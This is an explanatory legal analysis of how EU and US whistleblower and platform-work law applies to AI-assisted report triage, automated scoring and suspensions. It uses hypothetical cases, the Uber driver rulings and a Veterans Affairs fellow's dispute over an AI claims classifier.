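Suppose a technician on a fixed-term contract at a food company anonymously reports that the head of her laboratory has been altering salmonella results. The company's reporting software uses a language model to summarise each report, score its credibility from 0 to 100 and send it to a department. The software closes any report that scores below 30.

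The software can acknowledge a worker's report within seconds, well within the Directive's seven-day limit. But the text of the report also goes to the vendor's servers, and perhaps to those of another company that hosts the model. An outside firm that runs a channel has to meet the same safeguards as the employer, so the employer needs to know who at each firm can open the text. The web form can also breach the Directive, which forbids collecting details that clearly have no bearing on the report.

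Next, the model writes a summary: "The technician covering Thursday's late shift saw the head of the laboratory change test results." The summary doesn't name the reporter, but anyone with the staff rota can identify her. *Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle* (Staufer, Pallas and Berendt, 2024) gives an invented example of the same problem. The phrase "our group meeting" in a report narrows the possible authors to five employees, and a detail about what happened afterwards narrows them to the one who stayed behind. Writing style can also identify a reporter. In another version of the example, a misspelling may be typical of one employee, and the word order suggests a native speaker of German or Dutch.

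A language model can remove some of these clues. Staufer and colleagues built a tool that replaces risky words with the reporter's help, then has a language model rewrite the text in a neutral style. They tested it on film reviews by 62 people. A program that had identified the right reviewer 98.81% of the time did so 31.22% of the time after the rewriting. A random guess would be right 1.6% of the time, so the text still contained plenty of information about its author. The rewriting also changed the meaning somewhat, and an investigator may need a detail that identifies the reporter, such as the technician's late shift, to know which test results to check.

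The closest evidence on how easily a manager with a chatbot could unmask a whistleblower comes from academic publishing. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) gave language models the title and abstract of a paper and five possible authors from the same field. The best model put the right author first 42% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The human researchers tested did so only 11% of the time, worse than guessing, so the comparison with humans isn't very informative.

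The models did much worse when the five candidates worked on very similar topics. In that test, the right author was on the model's shortlist about 51% of the time, but the shortlist had 2.78 names on average, so a random shortlist of that length would have done just as well. A laboratory where everyone does the same job is more like this harder test. But Gloire and Mitra used models from 2024 and gave them no samples of the candidates' writing, whereas an employer has years of emails from each employee. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) combined a language model with statistics on writing style and identified the writers of news articles with high accuracy. A company should therefore assume that a reader could identify the author from the original text, and let as few people as possible see it.

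### A low score closes the case

If the model scores the technician's report at 22 because it is anonymous, clumsily written and has no documents attached, and the software then closes it, the company has probably broken its duty of diligent follow-up. The Directive defines follow-up as action to assess whether the allegations are accurate and, where relevant, to deal with the breach. The score only measures how convincing the report looks, and nobody has checked a test result.

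Countries may let public authorities close reports that are clearly minor, or that repeat earlier ones without adding anything meaningful, as long as the authority gives the reporter its reasons. The Directive gives companies no equivalent option. The company also owes the technician an explanation within three months, and it would struggle to give one if all it had was the number 22.

Automatically closing reports that seem abusive is also a bad idea because it would reject many made in good faith. EQS Group's *4 in 10 companies exposed to misconduct in their organization* (2025) found that companies judged about 10% of the reports they received to be abusive, meaning that the sender wanted to damage someone's reputation. The share was the same whether or not the channel allowed anonymity, which is a reason not to treat anonymous reports as less credible. At that rate, a filter that catches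 90% of abusive reports and wrongly rejects 10% of the others would reject 90 abusive reports and 90 good-faith ones out of every 1,000 received. A real filter may well be worse, particularly if the company trains it on its own past decisions. One study that Nowers reviews, based on interviews with 16 whistleblowers and 32 professionals who support them, found that an organisation's first impulse is typically to discredit the reporter. The sample is small, and people with bad experiences may be more willing to talk, but a model trained on such an organisation's files would reproduce that bias.

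As under US discrimination law, closing the case doesn't end the technician's protection against reprisals.

### The report reaches the wrong person, or the wrong system

If the model instead labels the report "laboratory quality", the software may send it to the head of the laboratory, the man it accuses. He isn't impartial or authorised to see it, and he may be able to work out from the rota who wrote it. The software could check each recipient against the names in a report, but this one might say only "my boss", and the software would have to identify her to know who her boss is. It is safer to send every report to a small central team and let a person on that team decide who else needs to see it. Conflicts of interest are a common weakness in these channels even without AI, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *New Report Finds EU’s Whistleblower Protections Universal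 but Uneven*.

The text can also reach other systems after the case ends. A software assistant that searches all company documents might retrieve it when a manager asks about the laboratory's staff. The company might use old reports to train its next scoring model, or add the number of reports per team to a model of staff turnover, much as Whole Foods reportedly used tipline calls in its union heat map. In a team of five, even a count may reveal the reporter. The Directive requires companies to keep a record of every report, but for no longer than is necessary and proportionate, and the confidentiality rule still applies to the stored text. Separating the channel's database from other systems would prevent most of these leaks.

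### What the employer has to prove

The Directive lists fifteen forms of retaliation that countries must ban, along with threats and attempts. Many are decisions that employers can now leave to software, such as changes to working hours, negative performance assessments and the withholding of training or promotion. The list also includes not renewing a temporary contract, and refusing a permanent contract to a temporary worker who had a legitimate expectation of one, which is roughly what happened in the first warehouse this report describes.

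Seven months after her report, the technician's contract comes up for renewal. A program ranks her at 61, the cut-off is 65, and the company lets her go. If she sues, Article 21(5) gives her a burden of proof shift, a rule that makes the accused organisation prove that the complaint did not cause the harm. The differences from the US rules are large:

| Law | What the worker must prove | What the employer must then prove |
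|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Protected activity, harm, the employer's knowledge, but-for causation | Nothing, though it has to state a reason |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Protected activity, harm, the employer's knowledge or suspicion, contributing factor | That it would have done the same anyway, by clear and convincing evidence |
| Whistleblower Directive | A report the Directive protects, and harm | That it had "duly justified grounds" |

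The technician doesn't have to prove that anyone knew of her report. The company may still argue that nobody did, since the Directive defines retaliation as something "prompted by" a report, but it would need evidence. This is the opposite of *Dominguez*, where the guard lost because he couldn't show what his managers had heard.

The Directive is less clear about how much the employer has to prove. Article 21(5) refers to "duly justified grounds", but under the stricter wording of the preamble, the employer should show that its action was "not linked in any way" to the report. The picker's scores show when this difference matters, assuming that he reported something the Directive covers. At his usual speed he would have scored 94 without his report, so the company would probably lose on either wording. The slower picker would have scored 83.5 without it, still below the cut-off of 85, so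 the company arguably had justified grounds to dismiss him. But the report lowered the score that the program acted on, so the company could hardly claim there was no link.

### Records that can answer the presumption

As in a Sarbanes-Oxley case, the company needs the old inputs and the old version of the program. It could then run a replay test to see whether the technician would still score below 65 without her report and its proxies. It would also need the scores and outcomes of the other people in the same ranking, and logs of every person and system that opened her report. If a language model helped produce the score, the company should also have kept the prompt and the original answer, because such models can give different answers to the same prompt.

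If the vendor has since replaced the program and kept no copy, the company can still point out that the old version had no field for whistleblower reports. But it can't rule out that the head of the laboratory guessed who reported him and marked her down, or that the program counted the hours she spent with investigators. Under the Directive, the company could lose the case because of the missing records, whereas under Title VII they would mostly hurt the worker.

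These records also create a confidentiality problem. To show that the report played no part, someone has to compare the contract file with the report file, and that person will learn who the reporter was. The company could store the two files separately and let only authorised staff compare them, and only after a claim arrives. If it deletes its access logs early to protect the reporter, it may also destroy its best evidence that her manager never saw the report.

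An anonymous reporter also needs a record, because she must prove that the report was hers. A reporting channel can easily provide one by giving each reporter a private code when she submits the report.

The shift in the burden of proof may be weaker in practice than on paper. Nowers cites a 2026 report in which Transparency International, the anti-corruption group, found that many national laws copy the Directive's wording without ensuring that the burden moves to the employer. Penalties range from €15 to €1 million, and authorities rarely impose them. The European Commission is evaluating the Directive and is due to report by the end of 2026.

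### How much AI these channels use

The available surveys asked about AI too broadly to show how many reporting channels use it. EQS Group, which sells reporting software, and a Swiss university surveyed 2,200 companies in seven countries. They found that 45% used AI to investigate or prevent misconduct, which could include anything from fraud detection to chatbots. Email was still the most common internal channel, offered by 70%, compared with 48% for web-based systems.

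The law firm White & Case surveyed 265 senior compliance, legal and risk professionals around the world. Among those who used AI in compliance and investigations, 88% used it to summarise documents and 85% to review them, according to JD Supra's *Artificial Intelligence in the Compliance Function*. Whistleblower reports are an obvious thing to summarise, but these figures don't show how often companies use AI to summarise them, or whether anyone lets a model close a case.

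The main argument for AI is the workload. The median organisation received a record 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, and the median case took longer to close, according to NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Vorfallmanagement Benchmark Executive Summary und regionale Daten-Highlights* (2026). NAVEX sells software for handling these reports, so it benefits if companies seem overwhelmed. Its data also cast some doubt on the claim that AI saves time, and the company has suggested that AI tools may be adding steps to the process.

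A model could also apply the same criteria to every report, while two tired case handlers might not. This is an advantage if the criteria are good. Bad criteria will make the model repeat the same mistake in every case, though an auditor may detect a repeated mistake more easily than the scattered errors of many people.

In a survey by the software vendor Case IQ, US employees said they would be more comfortable reporting to a chatbot or voicebot than directly to HR. Those with doubts worried that the company could trace the report to them or that the software would misunderstand it. Among US employees, 83% thought companies should have to explain how their reporting tools use AI. Nearly 70% had no concerns about such tools, a higher share than in France or Canada, according to Case IQ, so the US preference for chatbots may not carry over to Europe. That preference may also reflect employees'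 views of HR more than their views of chatbots.

AI is best suited to jobs such as translating a report, acknowledging it and reminding the investigator of the three-month deadline, because mistakes there are usually easy to notice and fix. It is least suited to closing reports, because a reporter who gets no answer may never try again, and the company may never learn about the problem.

### Reports about AI itself

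The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, extends this protection to people who report breaches of that Act. Article 87, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the Whistleblower Directive to them. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* reports that the Commission gave 2 August 2026 as the start date. Some countries may apply it late, according to the guide at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

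Whistleblowers can report to their employer, a national authority or the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models. The AI Office has an encrypted reporting tool that accepts reports in any official EU language and lets anonymous whistleblowers answer follow-up questions. The office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within fourteen whether the case falls within its powers, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Before August 2026, people who used the tool were promised confidentiality but had no automatic protection against retaliation for reporting a breach of the AI Act.

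The Commission announced the start date before the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that enforcement still began on 2 August, but *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that penalties for high-risk AI are on hold. The high-risk category includes much of the software that employers use to hire, promote and dismiss people. An employee who reports such a program may therefore be told that the rule she cites doesn't apply yet. She could answer that the Directive also covers breaches that are very likely to occur. She may have a stronger case if the program also misuses personal data, since the Directive has covered data protection from the start.

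## The EU Platform Work Directive and appeals against automated suspensions

People who drive or deliver through an app can lose their work when software blocks their account. The Platform Work Directive, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), regulates these decisions and appeals against them, and protects people who complain. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Before that, drivers relied mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The best-known results are three rulings from April 2023.

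### The Uber and Ola rulings

A group of drivers, most of them from London, took Uber and the Indian ride-hailing company Ola to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal with help from the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU). They wanted to know how software matched them with passengers, set fares and estimated the probability that a driver was committing fraud (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*). A driver who suspects retaliation needs the same information, although these cases weren't about retaliation.

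Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, reports that Uber told the court its software looked for fraud with dozens of rules, and that two members of a risk team then made the decision after considering other facts. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court found that Uber had not shown the team's work to be much more than a "purely symbolic act". Uber had no examples or figures of cases in which the team, which worked in Kraków, had talked to a blocked driver before deciding.

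The court held that three of the four decisions were fully automated and broke the GDPR. The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed them before closing the account. A platform that wants to convince a court that a person made the decision should therefore record what the reviewer looked at, whether the reviewer talked to the worker, and how often reviewers overrule the software.

The companies also had to disclose the factors behind their automated decisions and roughly how much each counted. They objected that these were trade secrets, and Uber added that fraudsters could use the details to avoid detection. Both worries are reasonable, but the court held that they did not justify withholding everything.

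The rulings also help drivers who keep their accounts but get fewer rides. In 2021 a lower court accepted Uber's argument that automated matching had no significant effect on drivers, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. The appeals court granted most of the drivers' requests, including those about matching, but limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. Metikoš criticizes this limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes.

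The drivers won in court but still didn't get their explanation. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had failed to comply in the case of two drivers and owed €584,000, or €4,000 a day for 146 days, with more due for each further day. According to the union ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber had sent more details about its human review, a review the appeals court had already dismissed as symbolic.

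In 2020 a French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automatically deactivating drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French authority. The case covered incidents from 2018 to 2022. Uber has stopped the violations but has appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

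### A courier contests her suspension

Suppose a courier delivers meals in a country that has written the directive into its law. The platform's fraud program suspends her account because her phone appeared to be 200 metres from the customers when she marked three meals as delivered. Tall buildings had disturbed the phone's signal. She asks for a review the same day. On the ninth day a reviewer clears her and restores the account, but by then she has missed six booked shifts.

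Under Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive, a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. A platform therefore breaks the directive as soon as its software suspends someone automatically. The GDPR allows some fully automated decisions, for example when a contract makes them necessary, but Article 10(5) has no exceptions. It doesn't seem to allow even a short automatic freeze pending human review, so a platform may need reviewers on duty at night to deal with stolen accounts.

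The courier can easily prove that she was locked out, but only the platform's records show whether a person made the decision. The directive doesn't specify who has to prove this. In Amsterdam, Uber lost because it couldn't explain what its reviewers had contributed, and other courts may well take the same approach. Article 21 requires member states to let courts order a platform to hand over relevant evidence, including confidential material.

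Article 11 governs her appeal. It sets these duties for the platform:

- It must give her written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect.
- It must explain the decision and give her a contact person who has the authority and training to discuss it.
- It must answer a request for review in writing within two weeks.
- If the decision infringed her rights, it must correct it within two weeks of making it, or pay compensation if correction is impossible.

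The platform met the deadline for the review, but it would need dated copies of its reasons and its reply to show that it met the others. The deadline for correction is odd because it starts before the courier objects. If she waited ten days to ask for a review, the platform could answer on time and still miss the deadline for correcting the mistake.

Article 11 covers decisions that software has "taken or supported", so it removes the limit that Metikoš criticized. A platform can't avoid explaining a suspension by having an employee approve it.

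Mistaken suspensions may be common. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. Simet and Bacciarelli work for Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for stronger rules, and Texas may not be typical of Europe.

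### Fewer jobs after the appeal

The courier's account works again, but she now gets about 35 jobs a week instead of 50. The dispatch program starts each courier at 100 points and subtracts 2 for each booked shift they missed in the past four weeks and 10 for each support case that needed a human reviewer. Couriers with at least 85 points get the first offers. Her six missed shifts and one support case leave her with 78. The platform only wanted to reward reliability and reduce its support costs.

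Without the support case, she would have 88 points and get the first offers again, so her request for a review is a but-for cause of the drop. A replay test should remove only the support case and keep her account open. Otherwise the platform could argue that without the request she would still be suspended and have no jobs at all, and that argument would let it penalize anyone who wins an appeal.

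Article 22, the main rule on retaliation, requires member states to protect workers from "any adverse consequences resulting from a complaint lodged with the digital labour platform". This wording suits decisions made by software because it mentions neither motive nor knowledge. The courier wouldn't have to show that anyone resented her request or even knew about it, whereas under Title VII her claim could fail on the knowledge requirement.

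However, Article 22 doesn't shift the burden of proof, so she has to prove the link herself unless national law helps her. She can see only that her jobs have fallen by 30%, which could also be because the platform hired more couriers or because fewer people order meals in warm weather.

Article 9 gives her a way to find out. If she asks, the platform must disclose the main parameters of its automated decisions, their relative importance, and how her behavior affects those decisions. She can also get a copy of the data her work has generated. With both, she could calculate the 78 points herself. If the platform left out the support cases on the grounds that they were not a "main" parameter, she would probably need a court order under Article 21.

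The missed shifts need a different argument because the suspension, not her complaint, caused them. Article 11 requires the platform to correct a wrongful decision, and the correction is arguably incomplete while six absences stay on her record. The platform could prevent the problem by deleting such absences whenever it restores an account.

She could also argue that a person, not software, should have made the decision to give her fewer jobs. Article 10(5) requires a human to make any decision to restrict an account, and the directive's preamble counts limiting access to work assignments as a restriction. If every small change in ranking counted, no platform could assign jobs automatically, so courts will probably require a substantial cut. A loss of 30% might qualify. A Dutch class action makes a similar argument under the GDPR. It claims that Uber illegally lets software alone allocate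 rides and set drivers' pay, according to *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, published by the Dutch judiciary (Rechtspraak).

In 2020 a court in Bologna held a similar scoring rule unlawful, as Simet and Bacciarelli recount. Deliveroo's system in Italy cut riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they were sick or on strike. Attendance was a proxy for striking, as it was in *Great Dane*.

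### If the platform closes her account

Suppose the platform also closes accounts that fall below 80 points, and an employee approves closing the courier's account. Article 23 forbids platforms from dismissing people, or doing anything equivalent, because they used their rights under the directive. It also forbids preparing to do so. If a platform kept a list of accounts to close and ranked it by number of support cases, the list alone could be a breach.

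The courier can demand the platform's reasons in writing. If she sues, she has to establish "facts from which it may be presumed" that the platform closed her account because she used her rights. The platform must then prove that it had other grounds. The Whistleblower Directive shifts the burden of proof more easily, requiring only a protected report and some harm. Still, a formula that deducts 10 points for requesting a review should be enough for most judges to presume retaliation.

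The platform would probably lose, because without the request she would have stayed above 80. As with the slow order picker, it would have a much better defense if her absences alone had put her below the cut-off.

According to the preamble, suspending an account is equivalent to dismissal for this purpose. A 30% cut in jobs probably isn't, so the burden of proof would shift to the platform if it closed the courier's account but not if it only gave her less work. This seems to be the directive's main weakness on retaliation, because a platform could get rid of complainants by sending them fewer jobs until they left.

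Article 23 protects only people who use rights under the directive, such as the right to a review, so a courier who complained about a dangerous loading bay would have to rely on Article 22 or other laws. It is unclear whether Article 22 covers every complaint to a platform or only those about rights in the directive.

### Predicting who will complain

Article 7 applies from the start of recruitment, whether or not anyone has complained. It bans platforms from processing personal data to predict whether people will exercise fundamental rights, including the rights to join a union, bargain and take collective action. It also bans them from inferring union membership or processing workers' private conversations. Unlike US law, it doesn't require an adverse action, so a platform breaks it by making the prediction, even if nobody uses it.

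A platform would therefore break the law if it scored its couriers the way the consultancy IRI scored hospital employees. The legality of a map like Whole Foods' is less clear, because the map might contain only totals for each area and no personal data.

The list of rights in Article 7 is not exhaustive, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees access to a court, so a model that predicted which couriers would sue would probably be illegal too. It is less clear whether a platform may plan its support staff's shifts by predicting who will contact them. The dispatch formula doesn't violate Article 7, because it counts past complaints and doesn't make predictions.

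### Evaluating the system

Platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. If an evaluation shows that decisions have infringed someone's rights, or that there is a high risk of discrimination, the platform must prevent such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or switching it off.

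Like the yearly tests in the No Robot Bosses Act, these evaluations could miss the 10-point penalty for support cases, because the directive doesn't explicitly require comparing complainants with other workers. The penalty also lasts only four weeks, while evaluations can be two years apart, so many couriers could lose work before anyone examined it.

Staff who oversee and evaluate these systems must have the authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing their job. This protection should also apply when software manages the staff. For instance, a platform could breach it by counting every override as an error in an employee's performance score. The directive doesn't explicitly extend the protection to the contact persons who explain decisions to couriers, although they may face similar pressure.

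### Who has which rights

Many platforms treat their couriers as self-employed, and some of the directive's protections depend on whether that is correct. Article 5 presumes that a courier is an employee if the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls her work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Employment status can still be disputed. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to treat all Uber drivers as employees, according to a summary by the EU research agency Eurofound, *Uber ruling Dutch court rejects blanket employee status for drivers* (2026).

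| Rule | Employees | Self-employed | Oversight staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predicting the use of rights (Article 7) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Information about the system (Article 9) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human decision on suspension (Article 10(5)) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explanation and review (Article 11) | Yes | Yes, except "business users" | No |
| Protection from adverse treatment | Yes (Article 22) | Probably (Article 22) | Yes (Article 10(2)) |
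| Burden of proof shift on dismissal (Article 23) | Yes | Probably | No |

"Business users" are people who sell to consumers through a platform in a commercial or professional capacity, and a separate 2019 regulation covers them. The exception for business users could matter a great deal, since a platform may argue that a self-employed courier is one and has no right to a review under Article 11.

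The table uses "probably" because the Directive is ambiguous. Articles 22 and 23 protect every "person performing platform work", a term that includes the self-employed. But under Article 1, people without an employment relationship are covered only by the rules on algorithmic management that protect their personal data. The most sensible reading is that a self-employed courier is protected at least when she uses her rights under those rules, because otherwise a platform could punish her for asking why it suspended her.

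These rules don't cover the order picker or the laboratory technician, because their employers aren't platforms. The rules do cover couriers who work for a platform's subcontractor, because Article 3 requires member states to give them the same level of protection as couriers who contract directly with the platform.

### Four countries met the deadline

All but four member states missed the deadline for transposing the directive into national law, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done so. The fourth was apparently Lithuania, because Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, includes it in the article's tags with the other three. About half of the remaining countries were debating a law, and eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not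 published a draft.

The directive leaves countries several choices on retaliation, though it is too early to say how much their laws will differ in practice. A country may extend the shift in the burden of proof to couriers who lose jobs rather than their accounts. It may also decide not to apply the shift in courts that investigate the facts themselves, which could leave a dismissed courier worse off than one in another country.

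Penalties may vary even more. If a platform breaks the rules on prediction, human decisions or explanations, data protection authorities can fine it as much as for a serious GDPR violation, up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Each country sets its own penalties for retaliation, and these need only be "effective, dissuasive and proportionate". A platform may therefore risk a much larger fine for failing to explain a suspension than for punishing the courier who complained about it.

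In the other 23 countries, a courier normally can't sue a private company for breaching a directive that her government hasn't put into law. She can still use the GDPR, which applies throughout the EU, and existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that are late, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for implementing the Whistleblower Directive late.

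### Whether transparency is enough

Unions mostly doubt that governments will enforce the rules. In 2023 the ADCU's general secretary, James Farrar, said the directive would be a "pointless paper tiger" unless governments got serious about enforcement. According to Stawiska, unions also warn that some countries plan to weaken existing labor laws. Under Article 26, however, the directive is not a valid reason to reduce workers' protection.

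Uber says it already treats drivers fairly. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company called the Dutch fine disproportionate and said its policies include human reviews. Platforms have a legitimate interest in keeping some fraud rules secret, but not in hiding penalties for complaining, since a courier can't use knowledge of those penalties to cheat.

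Some scholars think explanations are the wrong remedy, or at least an insufficient one. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy": most people lack the time, money and expertise to use the information they receive. The Amsterdam cases support this view. The drivers had a union and a lawyer, and Uber still hadn't given two of them a proper explanation six months after they won. A courier who has just lost 30% of her jobs is in a worse position, particularly if she fears losing the rest by asking more questions.

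The directive partly answers this objection, because several of its rules don't depend on an individual courier understanding the algorithm. Article 19 lets unions and other representatives bring cases on behalf of workers, and a union could compare the scores of hundreds of couriers. The ban on prediction and the requirement that a human make the decision also apply whether or not anyone asks for an explanation.

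These rules do less about couriers' dependence on companies that can easily replace them. In Germany, platforms often use subcontractors, and a courier may not know which company to complain to. The upper house of parliament has suggested requiring platforms to employ couriers directly. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports this proposal, and the government was considering it in September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). Direct employment would make clear which company was responsible for the 10-point penalty, though it wouldn't remove the penalty.

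## Critics of government systems: a Veterans Affairs employee and Robodebt claimants

Critics of automated government systems include the staff who test the software and the citizens who depend on it. A former fellow at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) says the agency removed him because he had shown that an AI tool was delaying veterans' benefits. In Australia, the government gave journalists personal information about people who had publicly criticized it during Robodebt, an unlawful scheme of automated welfare debts. In both cases people, not software, chose the alleged punishment, so a court or inquiry can ask the usual questions about what those people knew and wanted.

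### An AI tool that was supposed to save time

Babatunde Oguntade joined VA in October 2020 as a Presidential Innovation Fellow, one of the technical specialists whom the US government hires for short periods. His task was to shorten the wait for decisions on disability benefits. Oguntade (2021) wrote on the fellowship's website that his expertise was in process engineering and machine learning.

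VA was already using the Claims Attributes API, a tool that relied on an AI classifier. The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal agency that houses the fellowship, describes what seems to be the same classifier. If a veteran writes "ringing in my ears", the software files the complaint under "hearing loss", and the veteran can get an appointment with an audiologist. According to the fellowship's website, Presidential Innovation Fellows, the software processed more than 400,000 claims without human help, 24 times as many as before, and saved $1.5 million in labor costs.

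VA also expected the tool to shorten the wait for a decision by three to five days, according to Santiago (2026), in *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool*. But Oguntade's analysis of 716,000 claims suggested that the tool added five days on average, and nine weeks for complicated claims. Both sets of figures could be right, because they measure different things. A classifier can save a clerk a few minutes and still delay the claim, for example if a wrong category leads to the wrong medical examination.

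Santiago gives this sequence of events for 2021:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Oguntade tells his supervisor that his first dataset doesn't support the claimed gains |
| April | He publishes a blog post about the problems, with VA's approval |
| May | He takes his concerns to the chief technology officer, after VA has repackaged the tool without changing the classifier |
| By early July | The chief technology officer recommends ending his appointment, and VA withdraws the tool the next day |
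| July 7 | VA removes him, with a performance rating of "Fully Successful" |

### Allegations that deserve a hearing

Oguntade appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears federal employees' cases. The board dismissed his whistleblower appeal before any hearing on why VA had removed him. On September 22, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reversed that dismissal in *Oguntade v. MSPB*.

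The court found only that Oguntade had alleged gross mismanagement in enough detail for the Board to hear his case. It did not decide whether the tool had delayed claims by five days or whether VA had removed him for saying that it had. VA hasn't had to justify the removal yet because the Board, not VA, was the opposing party in this appeal.

The best support for his criticism is VA's own reason for withdrawing the tool, which was that its model "likely does not reduce Veteran benefit decision wait times". That is milder than his allegation, since a tool can fail to help without doing harm. His analysis could also be misleading, however large the sample, if VA used the tool more on claims that would have taken longer anyway.

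The Veterans Affairs employee does not have to be right about every number to be protected. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most federal employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In *Yomi v. MSPB* (2025), the Federal Circuit applied the usual test of reasonable belief, which is whether a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts could have reached the same conclusion.

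An employee must take the complaint to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency, before appealing to the Board. To get a hearing, the employee must make an allegation that is plausible, relevant to the legal issues and more than a bare conclusion, so a vague complaint can fail even if it is true. In December 2025 the Federal Circuit (2025) upheld the dismissal of an appeal by the Kulkarnis, who had raised concerns about their colleagues' competence and about what they saw as VA's unsympathetic approach to veterans' claims.

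Gross mismanagement is particularly hard to prove for people who criticize software, because the error must be so serious that it is "not debatable among reasonable people". Oguntade had measurements, and he alleged that VA had resumed using an unmodified tool on live claims after he had warned that it didn't work. Because the agency handles more than 1.5 million claims a year, the court thought this could plausibly be a serious error. If he had said only that another classifier would be more accurate, VA could have replied that experts disagree.

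An agency can therefore weaken its critics' legal position by withholding data from them. An employee who sees a program make mistakes every day, but can't see the results across all claims, may be able to offer only an impression. VA employees still face this problem. In July 2026 Representative Nikki Budzinski said that some of them were reporting that claims software produced incorrect information (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). The law would be more likely to protect such reports if the employees recorded which claims went wrong and what happened to the veterans.

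One judge added that the ruling shouldn't discourage VA from experimenting with ways to reduce its backlog, though the agency seemed not to have responded to reasonable attempts to raise concerns. The ruling seems unlikely to discourage a careful experiment. VA could have tested the tool on some claims, compared waiting times and published the result. It would then have had less to fear from an employee who repeated the test.

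### Proof by knowledge and timing

At the hearing, Oguntade will have to prove that his disclosure was a contributing factor in his removal. The Act lets employees prove this through the "knowledge/timing test", by showing that the official responsible knew of the disclosure and acted soon enough afterwards for a reasonable person to conclude that it played a part. The Board has generally accepted gaps of up to a year or two.

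MSPB's *Case Report* (2022) explains that Percy Ledbetter, another VA employee, met this test after he made a disclosure to the inspector general and lost his job. Oguntade can probably meet it too, because the chief technology officer heard his concerns in May and recommended ending his appointment within about two months.

The federal whistleblower test is much easier for workers to meet than the Title VII test applied to Juan Dominguez, the security guard in the Tenth Circuit case. Whether the decision-maker knew matters under both laws, but a federal whistleblower who proves knowledge and close timing doesn't also need evidence of a retaliatory motive.

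Suppose a federal warehouse used the order picker's scoring formula, and an employee's score fell below the cut-off because of interviews about his disclosure. No official who knew about the disclosure chose to dismiss him, so the knowledge/timing test wouldn't help him. But the Act lists that test only as one example of circumstantial evidence. Its wording allows him to argue that the formula itself proves the link between his disclosure and his dismissal, though the Board might still want evidence that someone involved knew about the disclosure.

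The test would also fail an employee whose promotion program counted a disclosure-related case from four years earlier, because the gap would look too long.

### What Veterans Affairs would have to show

If Oguntade proves a contributing factor, VA must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have removed him anyway. This is a much higher standard than the usual one in civil cases, which asks only what is more likely than not. Judges consider three questions, known as the *Carr* factors after a 1999 decision:

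1. How strong was the agency's evidence for its action?
2. How strong a motive to retaliate did the officials involved have?
3. How does the agency treat similar employees who are not whistleblowers?

VA's most obvious argument is that fellowships are temporary and that the project had ended. But his rating was satisfactory, and his job of shortening waiting times still needed doing after the tool was withdrawn. On motive, his findings could have embarrassed the chief technology officer's team, which was extending the technology to new products, according to the fellowship's website. But VA withdrew the tool a day after the recommendation to remove him, so somebody there had apparently accepted at least part of his criticism. The third question depends on records that only VA has, such as those showing whether it ended other fellows' appointments early when their projects closed.

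Agencies can meet this demanding standard. Ms. Sanicola, a VA supply technician on a two-year probation, showed that two of her disclosures contributed to her dismissal. She still lost because VA proved that it would have dismissed her without them, and the Federal Circuit appeals court agreed in *Sanicola v. DVA* (2026). VA failed to prove this in Ledbetter's case. Other claims fail at an earlier stage. A Board judge rejected the claim of Ms. Rough, a call center worker dismissed for poor attendance, because she hadn't proved that she made a protected disclosure (Federal Circuit, 2025).

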